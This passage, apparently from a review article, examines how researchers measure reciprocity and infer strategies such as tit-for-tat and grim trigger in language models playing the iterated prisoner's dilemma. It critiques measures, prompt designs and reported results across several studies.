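| Reciprocity (partner's last move) | ½[p(CC) + p(DC)] − ½[p(CD) + p(DD)] | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Persistence (own last move) | ½[p(CC) + p(CD)] − ½[p(DC) + p(DD)] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Matching (whether the two moves agreed) | ½[p(CC) + p(DD)] − ½[p(CD) + p(DC)] | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

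The strategies "always cooperate" and "always defect" score 0 on all three differences. Grim trigger scores the same on each, so a conditional strategy can show some persistence.

The paper warns against a common shortcut, which is to compare only the rounds where the players' moves differed and treat p(CD) − p(DC) as a measure of reciprocity. Subtracting reciprocity from persistence gives

½[p(CC) + p(CD) − p(DC) − p(DD)] − ½[p(CC) + p(DC) − p(CD) − p(DD)] = p(CD) − p(DC).

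The p(CC) and p(DD) terms cancel, so the shortcut measures persistence minus reciprocity. It gives −1 for tit-for-tat, so a negative score seems to indicate reciprocity. But a player with p(CC) = 0.9, p(CD) = 0.6, p(DC) = 0.4 and p(DD) = 0.1 also reciprocates. Whatever it did last, it is 30 percentage points more likely to cooperate if its partner cooperated. Its reciprocity is therefore 0.3, but its persistence is 0.5, so its shortcut score is +0.2, which wrongly suggests that it rewards defection. The same happens with Grok 4.20, which has a reciprocity of 0.19 and a persistence of 0.69, and therefore a shortcut score of +0.50.

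Pooling also affects the persistence estimates, which combine agents told "You are cooperative" with agents told "You are selfish". Qwen cooperated 7% of the time under the cooperative instruction and 80% under the selfish one. If both groups ignored the past and cooperated at those fixed rates, their combined persistence would still be about 0.54, because a player who had just cooperated would probably be from the group told to be selfish, which cooperates far more often. Much of Qwen's measured persistence of 0.75 may therefore come from differences between games rather than habit within a game.

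All four outcomes also have to occur often enough. For some of its analysis, the paper dropped 38 of 250 combinations of model, language and payoff scale because at least one outcome had fewer than thirty observations.

### Strategy frequency estimation

Economists who study human players usually go further and estimate which named strategies the players follow. Their standard tool is strategy frequency estimation, which Bland (2025), in *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method*, traces to papers from 2011 and 2012. The researcher lists candidate strategies and assumes that each player follows one of them but makes the wrong move with probability γ, the tremble rate. For each player, the researcher works out what each strategy would have prescribed in every round, given the history so far. If strategy k agrees with player i's move in m rounds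 and disagrees in e rounds, the probability of those moves under k is

Pᵢ(k) = (1 − γ)ᵐ γᵉ.

The method then finds the value of γ and the share πₖ of players following each strategy that make the whole data set most probable. It does this by maximizing Σᵢ ln(Σₖ πₖ Pᵢ(k)), with nonnegative shares that add up to 1.

For example, suppose the partner plays C C D C C, the model plays C C C D D, and γ is 0.05.

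| Strategy | Moves it prescribes | Disagreements | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | C C C D D | 0 | 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774 |
| Tit-for-tat | C C C D C | 1 | 0.95⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 0.041 |
| Always cooperate | C C C C C | 2 | 0.95³ × 0.05² ≈ 0.002 |

If the three strategies were equally common beforehand, the probability that the model follows grim trigger is now about 95%. This estimate depends on round five, when the partner has returned to cooperation and the model is still defecting.

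Each disagreement divides the likelihood by 19 when γ is 0.05. The human participants who played without messages in *Playing Against the Machine* had an estimated γ of 0.165, so each disagreement divides the likelihood by only about 5. Identifying an erratic player's strategy therefore takes a longer record. The standard method also assumes that all players tremble equally often, though Bland relaxes this. The assumption is doubtful for a mixed group of language models, because one may follow its rule almost perfectly while another is erratic.

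The result depends on which strategies are on the candidate list. Win-stay lose-shift also prescribes C C C D D in this example, so adding it cuts the probability of grim trigger from 95% to about 49%. The method gives no share to a strategy missing from the list and attributes its moves to the listed strategies that come closest.

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) may have matched models to strategies the models weren't using. They had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all now old models, play hundred-round games against partners who cooperated at random with a fixed probability. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the best match was grim trigger against hostile partners, but always cooperate once the partner cooperated more than about 60% of the time. A strategy covers every history, so a player with one strategy should keep it whoever the partner is. A partner who cooperates 70%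 of the time still defects about thirty times in a hundred rounds, and a single defection sets off grim trigger. The models were probably reacting to how often the partner defected, which none of the strategies they were compared with does.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) checked the method on people in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They had participants state their strategies and compared these with estimates from the participants' round-by-round choices. The estimates recovered the strategies fairly well. Most participants chose always defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

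### Why successful cooperation is uninformative

Now suppose the partner in the example never defects and the model plays C C C C C. Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and always cooperate all prescribe these moves, so each has a likelihood of 0.774. More rounds of mutual cooperation wouldn't distinguish them. If every game in the data looks like this, 100% always cooperate fits as well as 100% grim trigger or any mixture of the three, and the software's choice among them is arbitrary.

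When players cooperate more, their moves reveal less about the conditions on which they cooperate. *Playing Against the Machine* counted the rounds that came after a defection in the same game, because those rounds can separate the strategies. Without messages, these made up 46.5% of all rounds. When people could chat with GPT-5.2 before each game, cooperation rose and the figure fell to 15.8%. The estimated share of tit-for-tat in GPT-5.2's play also fell, from 90% to 47%, which the study attributes to the histories the model faced rather than to a change in its strategy.

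Reading transcripts by eye doesn't settle which strategy an agent is using, and it may add a bias. *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* asked people to infer strategies from records of play. When several strategies fitted a record equally well, people tended to infer one that punishes.

One remedy is to plant defections. A programmed partner that plays C C D C D C separates four common strategies in six rounds:

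| Strategy | Moves against C C D C D C |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C C C C C C |
| Tit-for-tat | C C C D C D |
| Grim trigger | C C C D D D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C C C D D C |

Some of these sequences differ by a single move, so one tremble can still point to the wrong strategy, and the test needs to be repeated. A model may also interpret a program's defection for no visible reason as hostile or random, and respond differently than it would to a reliable partner that defects once by mistake.

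Another option is to add noise, so that some cooperative moves turn into defections or look like them. *Playing Against the Machine* describes an experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler in which players saw a signal of the partner's move that was correct only 90% of the time. Over five rounds, a partner who always cooperates has a 41% chance of appearing to defect at least once. But a player who knows that an apparent defection may be an error has a good reason to forgive it, so a forgiving strategy under noise doesn't prove that the player would forgive without it.

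A researcher can also ask what an agent would do after a history that never occurred. This is unusually easy with language models because the prompt can contain any history.

### Classifiers trained on known strategies

Some researchers train a program to recognize strategies. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, generated games played by always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift, some of them with errors in 5% of moves. They trained several classifiers to identify the strategy behind each sequence of moves. The best, an LSTM (a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time), correctly labelled about 94% of the games with errors. They then applied it to games played by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models, keeping only labels it assigned a probability above 0.9.

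That accuracy applies only to players who follow one of the four strategies. For anyone else, a probability above 0.9 means only that one label fits much better than the other three. Grim trigger was not among the four, so a player who made the moves C C C D D in the worked example would look like a win-stay lose-shift player. Win-stay lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B, at 46.5%, and in some of those games the model may have been playing grim trigger or something like it.

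The payoff-scaling paper, by much the same team, is more careful. It first checks which of the four strategies match a ten-round game exactly, and reports all that do. An LSTM ranks the matches and supplies the label by itself only if there are none. On artificial games it was right 98.5% of the time when few or no moves were errors, 93.6% when 10% were and 81.1% when 20% were. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano departed from the nearest strategy in about two rounds out of ten, at the edge of the range the team had tested. Of the games labelled tit-for-tat, 94.6% matched none of the four strategies exactly. In those games tit-for-tat was only the closest of four poor fits, and the paper treats the label only as a resemblance.

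### Prompt and design choices

All these methods describe how a model plays under a particular prompt. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) kept the payoffs fixed while changing the instructions and the format of the history, and found that either change could shift cooperation significantly.

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) told its models that they were playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma and had them choose between "cooperate" and "defect". *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) never named the game and called the moves blue and yellow. Even neutral labels can distort the results if they stay the same. In the payoff-scaling study, Option A always meant defection, so a model that favoured the first option would have looked uncooperative. *Large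 language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* guarded against this by drawing pairs of letters at random and shuffling their order.

The payoff-scaling prompts described a criminal interrogation and gave the payoffs as penalties. The paper suggests this may explain why Qwen cooperated so little when told to be cooperative, since "cooperative" could mean cooperating with the police as well as with a partner. The Arabic and Chinese versions described penalties but told the model to maximize its reward, so differences between languages may be due to differences in the instructions. Even multiplying every payoff by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged, altered cooperation.

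**History window.** Fontana and colleagues set Llama 2 against a partner that always defected. When the prompt showed the last ten rounds, the model settled on defection. When it showed the whole game, the model defected at first but drifted back to full cooperation after about fifty rounds. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played the same way with either window. *The Memory Curse*, which varied the window from zero to eighty rounds, found that longer histories eroded cooperation, so the effect of a longer window is not consistent across studies. Models may sometimes fail simply because they misread the prompt. Fontana and colleagues quizzed their models on the rules and past moves, and found that Llama 2 answered questions about totals much better once the prompt included running scores.

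Suppose a model knows that a game will last ten rounds, and it copies its partner until the last round and then defects. If its partner always cooperates, the model will answer cooperation with cooperation only 89% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Leaving out the last round, or analysing it separately, keeps last-round defection from being mistaken for weak reciprocity. Knowing the length can also change the effect of other parts of the prompt. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), assigning Llama players a personality had the clearest effect when they knew the number of rounds.

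**Sampling temperature** controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. At very low temperatures, repeated games come out nearly identical, so they add little evidence. At higher temperatures, random slips can be mistaken for generosity. Claude Opus 4.6, playing at a temperature of 1.0, cooperated after 4.5% of its partners' defections. The paper calls this moderate forgiveness, but the model also defected after 7.2% of its partners' cooperative moves, so both figures could partly reflect randomness. Fontana and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and repeated their tests at 0.1 and 1.0.

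The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat appear in countless books and articles, so a model may recall how people play the game instead of working out what its payoffs reward. Changing the labels may not prevent this, because the payoffs are also recognizable. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tests for recall with altered versions of familiar games. One version changes the story and the numbers. Another changes the payoffs so that cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. A model that still defects in the second version is following a remembered script. If a model cooperates in both the original game and the second version, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may be following the new payoffs or may cooperate whatever the payoffs are.

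## Asking models how they would respond to each possible history

Researchers can ask players in advance how they would respond to a defection, rather than waiting for one to happen. Economists call this the strategy method. Each participant states a choice for every situation that could arise, and the experimenter applies the choice for the situation that occurs. Reinhard Selten proposed an early version in 1967.

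### Conditional cooperation in people

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr had 44 students in Zurich play a public goods game in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens and could keep them or put them into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so a student who contributed one lost a net 0.6 tokens, while the other three gained 1.2 in total.

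Each student chose a single contribution and also filled in a 21-entry table stating what they would contribute if the others gave an average of 0 to 20 tokens. One randomly selected member of each group then contributed according to the table, while the other three contributed their single choices, so any table entry could cost its author money.

A purely selfish player would fill the table with zeros, and 13 students did. Another 22 offered more when the others gave more, though only four of them matched the others exactly and most tended to give less. Six students raised their contributions until the others gave about 10 tokens and then lowered them. The students played only once, so nobody could have been contributing to encourage others to cooperate later. Fischbacher and colleagues used the tables to explain why contributions usually fall when people repeat the game. If some players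 give nothing and most others give slightly less than the average, the average falls from one round to the next.

What people say they would do usually matches what they do. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) reviewed 29 comparisons between choices made in advance and choices made during play, and found no difference in 16, a difference in four and mixed results in nine. Punishment is the main exception. In one experiment, 42% of players punished a selfish choice after seeing it, but none did so when deciding in advance. In another, the experimenters recommended grim trigger, and eight of 30 choices departed from the strategies that players had submitted, typically because a player cooperated when grim trigger required defection. Advance answers understated punishment in the first experiment and overstated it in the second, so there is no simple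 correction.

### Five models and five questions

In January 2026, Pal and colleagues asked similar questions of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which newer models have since overtaken. The prompt described an interaction with another agent "over several rounds" and gave the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It called the moves L (cooperate) and R (defect) and never mentioned cooperation or the prisoner's dilemma. It then gave one of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, or stated that this was the first round, and asked for a single letter. The team asked each of the five questions 50 times, with settings that keep randomness low. Reiji Suzuki and Takaya Arita had queried Llama 2 in much the same way in 2024, for a simulation of how cooperative personalities evolve.

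The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated. The model's own move comes first, so CD means it cooperated and its partner defected.

| Model | First round | CC | CD | DC | DD | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Between grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
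| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and only Llama ever cooperated after a round in which only its partner had defected. Claude would retaliate once and then cooperate, whatever its partner did in the round when it retaliated. GPT-4o would never cooperate again after either player had defected. GPT-5 always cooperated after mutual defection, but only about half the time after it had defected on a cooperator. Llama cooperated 26% of the time when only its partner had defected and 56% of the time after mutual defection, whereas generous tit-for-tat would cooperate at the same rate in both cases.

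The strategy names are rough. The paper labels Gemini's answers here as approximately win-stay lose-shift, but it labels Gemini's behavior in a later experiment as grim trigger, even though Gemini again cooperated after 42% of mutual defections and almost never after DC.

### Testing the answers for equilibrium

The answers form a complete strategy, so Pal and colleagues could calculate how well it would do against any opponent. If any opponent can earn more against a one-round strategy than the strategy earns against a copy of itself, at least one of the 32 one-round strategies without randomness can too, so it is enough to check those 32.

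In a game that never ends, all five models' strategies were "partners", meaning that each cooperates fully with a copy of itself and is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching to another strategy. When the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies were still Nash equilibria.

The strategies that fail do so by small margins. Against Claude's Forgiver, a player who always defects alternately earns 5 and 1 points, starting with 5. That totals about 301 points in a game that lasts 100 rounds on average, compared with 300 for cooperating throughout. GPT-5's strategy has the same weakness. Gemini's strategy fails because it defects in 18% of first rounds, which lowers its average against a copy of itself to 2.96 points a round. Forgiver would average 2.98 against Gemini's strategy. Llama's strategy passes because it forgives 26%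 of defections, which is within the limit of about 33% at δ = 0.99.

### A shorter expected game

The next experiment added a sentence giving the probability w that the interaction ends after each round, with w set at 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat deters exploitation only when w is at most 33%, and grim trigger only when w is at most 50%.

Claude gave identical answers at every continuation probability. At 50%, the game lasts two rounds on average, and always defecting against Forgiver would earn an average of 7.3 points, compared with 6 for cooperating.

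Llama's answers hardly varied with w either, but they differed from its original ones. It had forgiven a quarter of defections when the prompt mentioned only "several rounds". Once the prompt stated a stopping probability, it never forgave one and played grim trigger almost perfectly. Because merely stating a probability changed Llama's answers, we can't tell from this experiment whether it is a forgiving player in general.

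GPT-5 and Gemini cooperated less when the game was more likely to end, as theory predicts. GPT-5 cooperated after DC in 43 of 50 trials at a 1% stopping probability and in 9 at 50%. Gemini opened with cooperation in 49 of 50 trials at 1% and in fewer than half at 50%. The paper's supplement gives two different sets of counts for how often GPT-4o cooperated after mutual defection, and neither rises or falls steadily with the stopping probability.

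The models that adjusted less nonetheless did better on the equilibrium test. Llama's strategy was a partner at all four stopping probabilities and GPT-4o's at all but 50%, while GPT-5's and Gemini's were never Nash equilibria. Grim trigger passes the test at every stopping probability in the experiment, so a model that always plays it will pass even if it ignores the stopping probability.

### A higher cost of cooperating

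Pal and colleagues also varied the payoffs. A player always received 10 for mutual cooperation and 0 for cooperating with a defector, but received 10 + x for defecting on a cooperator and x for mutual defection. A player who defects instead of cooperating therefore gains x whatever the partner does. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat can each sustain cooperation only if δ is at least x/10.

Claude kept to Forgiver for every x from 0 to 9. A constant defector alternates between 10 + x and x against Forgiver, an average of about 5 + x, so exploiting Claude earns more than cooperating with it once x exceeds 5. At x = 9, the defector would average about 14 points a round, compared with 10 for cooperating. Claude switched to tit-for-tat only at x = 10, where mutual defection earns as much as mutual cooperation and the dilemma disappears.

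Most of the other models became less cooperative as x rose, but in different ways. Gemini opened with cooperation in all 50 trials at x = 0 but in only five at x = 9. GPT-5 still opened with cooperation in 48 trials at x = 9, but it cooperated after mutual defection in only 24 trials, down from 50. GPT-4o switched abruptly from win-stay lose-shift to something close to grim trigger between x = 1 and x = 2.

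Llama's responses to a defection are hard to explain by incentives. As x rose from 0 to 10, it cooperated after a defection 50, 43, 13, 30, 17, 5, 17, 18, 22, 17 and 47 times. The last figure is the strangest, because at x = 10 there is nothing to gain from restoring cooperation. Llama may have been biased towards L, which always meant cooperation and always came first in the prompt. It also chose L in all 50 trials of a one-round version of the game, where defection is dominant.

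### Two rounds of history

With up to two past rounds in the prompt, there are 21 questions: one for the first round, four for the second and sixteen for later rounds. The longer history changed some answers considerably.

GPT-5 never forgave a defection when it saw only one past round. When it saw two, it cooperated after a defection in 46 of 50 trials if it had itself defected the round before, in which case the other player's defection could be seen as fair retaliation. Llama became more lenient and consistently withheld cooperation only after the other player had defected twice in a row, much like tit-for-two-tats. Its strategy was no longer an equilibrium, because a player who defected every other round would average about 3.7 points against it. Gemini's strategy wasn't an equilibrium either, but those of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were still partner strategies.

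Claude's two sets of answers lead to opposite predictions for some partners. Suppose the partner defects twice and then cooperates for good:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | D | D | C | C | C |
| Claude, from its one-round answers | C | D | C | C | C |
| Claude, from its two-round answers | C | D | D | D | D |

The one-round answers imply that Claude switches to cooperating in round three and cooperation lasts, but the two-round answers imply that it keeps defecting as long as its partner cooperates. The label "Forgiver" therefore describes how Claude answers when it sees one past round, and may not hold in a game where the prompt includes the whole history.

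### Ten rounds of actual play

Pal and colleagues also had the models play one another, with the full history in the prompt. Each of the 15 possible pairings, including each model with itself, played one game. When told the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When told it would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all its games, while the other four models cooperated to the end.

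Five models gave five different sets of answers but then made identical moves for nine rounds, so their moves in these games alone would not have shown that their strategies differed.

The paper treats last-round cooperation as a failure to exploit the partner, since defecting in a known last round earns more whatever the partner does. Claude and GPT-4o seem capable of this reasoning, because both defected in all 50 trials of the one-round game. But they may have responded differently to a partner who had cooperated nine times than to a stranger, as many people would. GPT-5's late defection requires only one step of reasoning, not backward induction, and defecting only at the end is the best play against a partner who would retaliate, such as a grim-trigger player.

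Newer models still differ. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with generous counterparts in the last round, while GPT-5.2 always defected.

### One added sentence

Adding one sentence to the original prompt produced the largest changes. The table gives the closest named strategy for each model, with ≈ marking an approximate match.

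| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | ≈ Always defect | ≈ Grim trigger |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | ≈ Always defect | ≈ Always defect |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | Always defect | ≈ Always defect | ≈ Always defect | ≈ Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger |
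| "Think about winning." | Always defect | ≈ Always defect | Always defect | ≈ Grim trigger | Grim trigger |
| "Play like a pro." | ≈ Win-stay lose-shift | ≈ Grim trigger | ≈ Grim trigger | ≈ Win-stay lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | Always cooperate | ≈ Forgiver | Always cooperate | ≈ Forgiver | ≈ Forgiver |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | Forgiver | ≈ Always cooperate | ≈ Forgiver | Forgiver | ≈ Forgiver |
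| "Think about fair outcomes." | Forgiver | ≈ Always cooperate | ≈ Forgiver | ≈ Forgiver | ≈ Forgiver |
| "Be a saint." | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | ≈ Forgiver |

Defection is a sensible response to being told to outscore a partner, since a rival strategy can never cooperate first. It is more surprising that "Maximize your own number of points" turned Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o from conditional cooperators into near-constant defectors. The prompt already said that the final reward was the total number of points, so the instruction added no new incentive. An instruction like this could easily appear in a working agent's prompt.

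Constant defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so these models still passed the equilibrium test after they stopped cooperating. Several cooperative sentences instead made models so forgiving that any opponent could profit by exploiting them.

### Tournaments between the inferred strategies

Pal and colleagues then calculated how the inferred strategies would score against one another in 15 settings, covering the neutral prompts, the stopping probabilities and the payoff changes. According to the main text, Claude won 12 of these tournaments and always finished in the top three, but the score tables in the supplement show it first in seven, including two ties, and last in two.

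The margins are often tiny. In the original setting, all the strategies except Gemini's earned 3 points a round against one another, so the ranking depended on how well each did against Gemini's, which occasionally opened with a defection. GPT-5 beat Claude by 14.9793 to 14.9792. Forgiver did worse as cooperation required giving up more points, and at x = 9 Gemini's suspicious strategy scored 56.3 and Claude's scored 44.8.

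Rankings also depend on whether a strategy plays against a copy of itself. When the prompt was to get more points than the other agent, Llama's grim trigger strategy came first with 6.9 points, ahead of the constant defectors with 5.1. Three of Llama's points came from cooperating with its own copy, and without them it would have finished last.

### From answers to live play

This method uses a separate prompt for each possible history, so the model answers about rounds it didn't play. A prompt may include "you chose R" even if the model would never have chosen R at that point. The answers show how a model is disposed to respond to a described situation, but they can't show whether it would follow the same rule from round to round as it plays a real game.

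The 50 repetitions don't help with this. The paper reports, for example, that 0 cooperative answers out of 50 imply a true rate between 0% and 7%. But with randomness turned down, that interval describes how consistently a model answers one particular prompt. It doesn't account for changes to the prompt, which were enough to change Llama's strategy.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared elicited answers with live play in Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. The largest version tested, with 32 billion parameters, filled in a shorter form of the contribution table that Fischbacher and colleagues gave students. It raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token the others gave, close to the range of 0.5 to 0.7 for human conditional cooperators. Over ten rounds of live play, however, human contributions fell by 0.91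 tokens a round, while the model's rose slightly. The model also kept contributing in a round announced as the last at all but one of the temperature settings.

Teo concludes that the models have a conditional rule but don't revise their play as the game goes on. The steady contributions are weak evidence that they don't revise it. Human groups include free riders who lower the average, whereas these groups consisted of copies of one model. If every member gives 5 tokens plus half of the others' average contribution, a group that starts at 8 tokens will rise towards 10 and stay there, with everyone following the rule. A better test would compare each model's contributions over the game with those its table predicts.

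No one appears to have published results from the five-question test for models newer than those above. Two studies are similar. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) put each case to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 50 times, but asked them to approve or disapprove of another player's action, not to choose a move. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) used newer models, including Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but had them write whole strategies before play began.

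## Play against programmed opponents

In a real game, a model's moves affect what happens to it next. The simplest way to study this is to pair the model with a programmed opponent, a fixed algorithm such as tit-for-tat. Experimenters know the opponent's rule and can use the same one for every model, so if two models play differently under the same prompt, the difference comes from the models or from chance.

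A programmed opponent follows the same rule against every model, but its moves may depend on how the model plays. Always defect defects every round, whereas tit-for-tat copies the model's previous move, so it defects in round two only against models that defected in round one.

Knowing the opponent's rule also lets researchers calculate the best reply to it. The table shows a player's expected points for the whole game when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and each round has a 70% chance of being followed by another.

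| Opponent | Player always cooperates | Player always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| Always defect | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Random (half and half) | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| Grim trigger | 10.0 | 7.3 |

Defecting earns more points against the first three opponents because nothing the player does changes their behaviour, so cooperating is the better strategy only against the two that react. A conditional cooperator would also cooperate with the unconditional cooperator, and would score lower than if it defected. High scores against programs are therefore poor evidence of reciprocity, especially when many of the programs never retaliate.

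### Early results

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 soon after its release. The prompt stated that each game would last ten rounds, and the payoffs were 10, 8, 5 and 0. Against an opponent that defected in round one and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated in round one and then defected in every later round.

GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. It earned 80 points, although constant defection would have earned 100, so it wasn't simply maximizing its score. Its play against both opponents matches grim trigger.

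The play stayed the same when Akata and colleagues reordered and relabelled the options, or replaced points with dollars or coins. In the version of their paper published in 2025, they report that both players cooperated in at most 10% of rounds in all but two of these variations. They also found that GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round or when they varied the chance that the game would continue.

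GPT-4's permanent defection was less clearly a mistake. It earned 90 points, while tit-for-tat would have earned 74, because this opponent never retaliated. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it returned to cooperation in round three, so it could forgive but needed a reason to treat the defection as an accident.

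Other models of the time distinguished less between opponents. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, cooperated in every round with every opponent, including the one that always defected. Claude 2 defected in nine of ten rounds against the opponent that always cooperated.

Fontana and colleagues repeated each hundred-round game against a random opponent 100 times. Llama 3 almost always cooperated with an opponent that cooperated every time, but otherwise cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. Grim trigger would behave similarly, cooperating in only about ten of the hundred rounds against an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time. Llama 2 switched abruptly from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating as the opponent became more cooperative. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually and did not fully cooperate even with an opponent that never defected.

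The study also scored the models on three traits that tit-for-tat combines. A *nice* player is not the first to defect, a *retaliatory* player answers an unprovoked defection at once, and a *forgiving* player resumes cooperation when the opponent does. No model had all three traits at any level of opponent hostility. The models retaliated against hostile opponents but rarely forgave them. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave friendlier opponents but rarely retaliated against them. However, the opponents moved at random, so a model's forgiveness or retaliation couldn't affect their later moves, and combining the two had no practical benefit.

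### A tournament with 240 strategies

*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (September 2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies, many from Axelrod's tournaments and their successors. Some games had a known length of fifty rounds. Others had a 5% chance of ending after each round, for an average of twenty rounds. Each pairing played twenty times.

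The paper concludes that the models did as well as the best classical strategies or better. It gives their average advantage as 12.6 wins per round but doesn't make clear what that unit means. The models' wins and their lead in points both grew steadily as games went on. But tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent within a game, so it never wins one outright. A player that wins often is exploiting some of its opponents, however it treats the others.

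The paper also describes the models as nice, provocable (quick to retaliate) and generous, but it gives little evidence for this. Its table of trait scores covers thirteen classical strategies and none of the models, and some of the scores look wrong. For example, suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with defection and then copies its opponent, has a retaliation score of 0%, although copying every defection should give 100%.

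The tournament paper also defines "forgiving" differently from Fontana and colleagues' study, counting a defection as forgiven only if the player cooperates in the next round. By that definition, a player that always retaliates, such as tit-for-tat, never forgives.

The more unusual part of the study changed the opponent's strategy in the middle of a game. When a cooperative opponent became a defector, the models' cooperation dropped by about 20% and then slowly recovered. The paper calls the recovery a rebalancing, but if the opponent was still defecting, cooperating more was a mistake. Ten people played under matching conditions:

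| Player and opponent | Rounds to adapt | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Model, fixed strategy | 2.1 | 81.4% |
| Person, fixed strategy | 3.2 | 78.5% |
| Model, one switch | 3.7 | 66.8% |
| Person, one switch | 5.4 | 62.3% |

In the paper's table, the models adapted faster than people and cooperated slightly more. But according to the introduction, the models were slower to adapt, and according to the discussion, people cooperated more after the switch. The paper also gives an average payoff of 4.25 points, but a player who cooperates in 81.4% of rounds can average at most 3.37, even if its partner always cooperates. The payoffs may cover different rounds or use a different scale. With only ten people and these inconsistencies, the result is at best a hint that models respond to a switch within a few rounds.

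### Reciprocator types in 25 models

The largest study of this kind, with 38 games and nearly 827,000 decisions, is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which Felipe Affonso published in April 2026. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models faced thirteen programs, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger, gradual and one that played the opposite of the model's last move. Models scored similarly on coordination and strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, so a general inability to play games is unlikely to explain the low rates.

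Affonso sorted the models by how often they cooperated after an opponent's cooperation and after its defection:

| Type | After cooperation | After defection | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Above 60% | Below 10% | 10: all six Claude models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 Flash |
| Grudge-holder | Above 60% | Below 3% | 3: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
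| Moderate reciprocator | At least 40%, but not strict | Lower than after cooperation | 6: GPT-4o Mini, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Ministral 14B, Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without extended reasoning |
| Weak reciprocator | 20–40% | Lower than after cooperation | 2: GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5.3 |
| Unconditional defector | Below 20% | Below 10% | 3: GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Anti-reciprocator | Lower than after defection | Higher than after cooperation | 1: Llama 3.3 70B |

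Twenty-one of the 25 models showed at least some reciprocity. The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is much less reliable. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated after five of 181 defections (2.8%), and cooperating once more would have made it a strict reciprocator. GPT-4.1 cooperated after only 1.5% of defections, which meets the definition of a grudge-holder, but the paper lists it as a strict reciprocator.

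The rates also combine ten games. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, but the others include a game in which a group contributes to a shared fund and one in which players decide whether to visit a bar that may be crowded. "Cooperation" has no clear meaning in the bar game, and an opponent's previous move matters differently in a group.

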